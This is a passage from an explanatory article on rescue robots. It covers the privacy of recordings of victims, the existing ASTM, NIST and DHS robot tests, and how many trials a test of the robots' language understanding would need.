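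Rescue workers themselves can also misuse images of victims. In 2022 a federal jury awarded $31 million to two relatives of people who died in the helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant, after Los Angeles County deputies and firefighters took and shared photographs of the dead. A robot records far more than a phone, and its network may copy the recordings to several companies.

A sensible compromise is to record everything during the rescue and restrict access afterwards. Medics need the live sound and investigators need the original recording, but the integrator's engineers can often work from a transcript with names removed. The system should log every access to the original. The robot can tell the victim, "I am recording so that medics can help you," without first making them accept a long privacy notice.

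### What robot tests don't measure

Buyers can already compare how well rescue robots move. ASTM International publishes test methods for response robots, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped to develop. Operators drive the robots over gaps, hurdles, stairs and rough ground, read eye charts through the robots' cameras and measure the range of their radios. The courses are standardised and operators repeat each task many times, so a fire service does not have to rely on advertising.

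Government evaluations add realistic missions. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Inside look* describes a four-day assessment in New Jersey in August 2025. Responders from six states tried three ground robots at a simulated chemical spill, on a rubble pile and in a building, where they used the robots to find role players acting as victims and talk with them about their condition. The responders then gave feedback on 20 criteria covering capability, usability and deployability. The criteria named in the article include battery life, arm strength, radio compatibility and ease of use, but none of those named measures whether a robot understands an order or gives a victim correct advice.

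The AI Act's technical standards don't yet fill that gap. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month. Such a standard can improve how a company finds and corrects mistakes, but a fire service can't learn from it how often a particular robot wrongly reports a stairwell as searched.

A language test would need many more trials than a staircase test. If a robot interprets 30 varied orders correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 orders in a row without an error, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The orders would have to resemble those given in a real rescue, and questions from victims would need a separate set of trials.

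The result of a language test would apply only to the version tested. A staircase test remains useful until someone changes the robot's tracks or motors, but a single software update can change every answer the robot gives. The contract should forbid the supplier from replacing the model without notice, and the fire service should repeat the language test before using the new version with victims.
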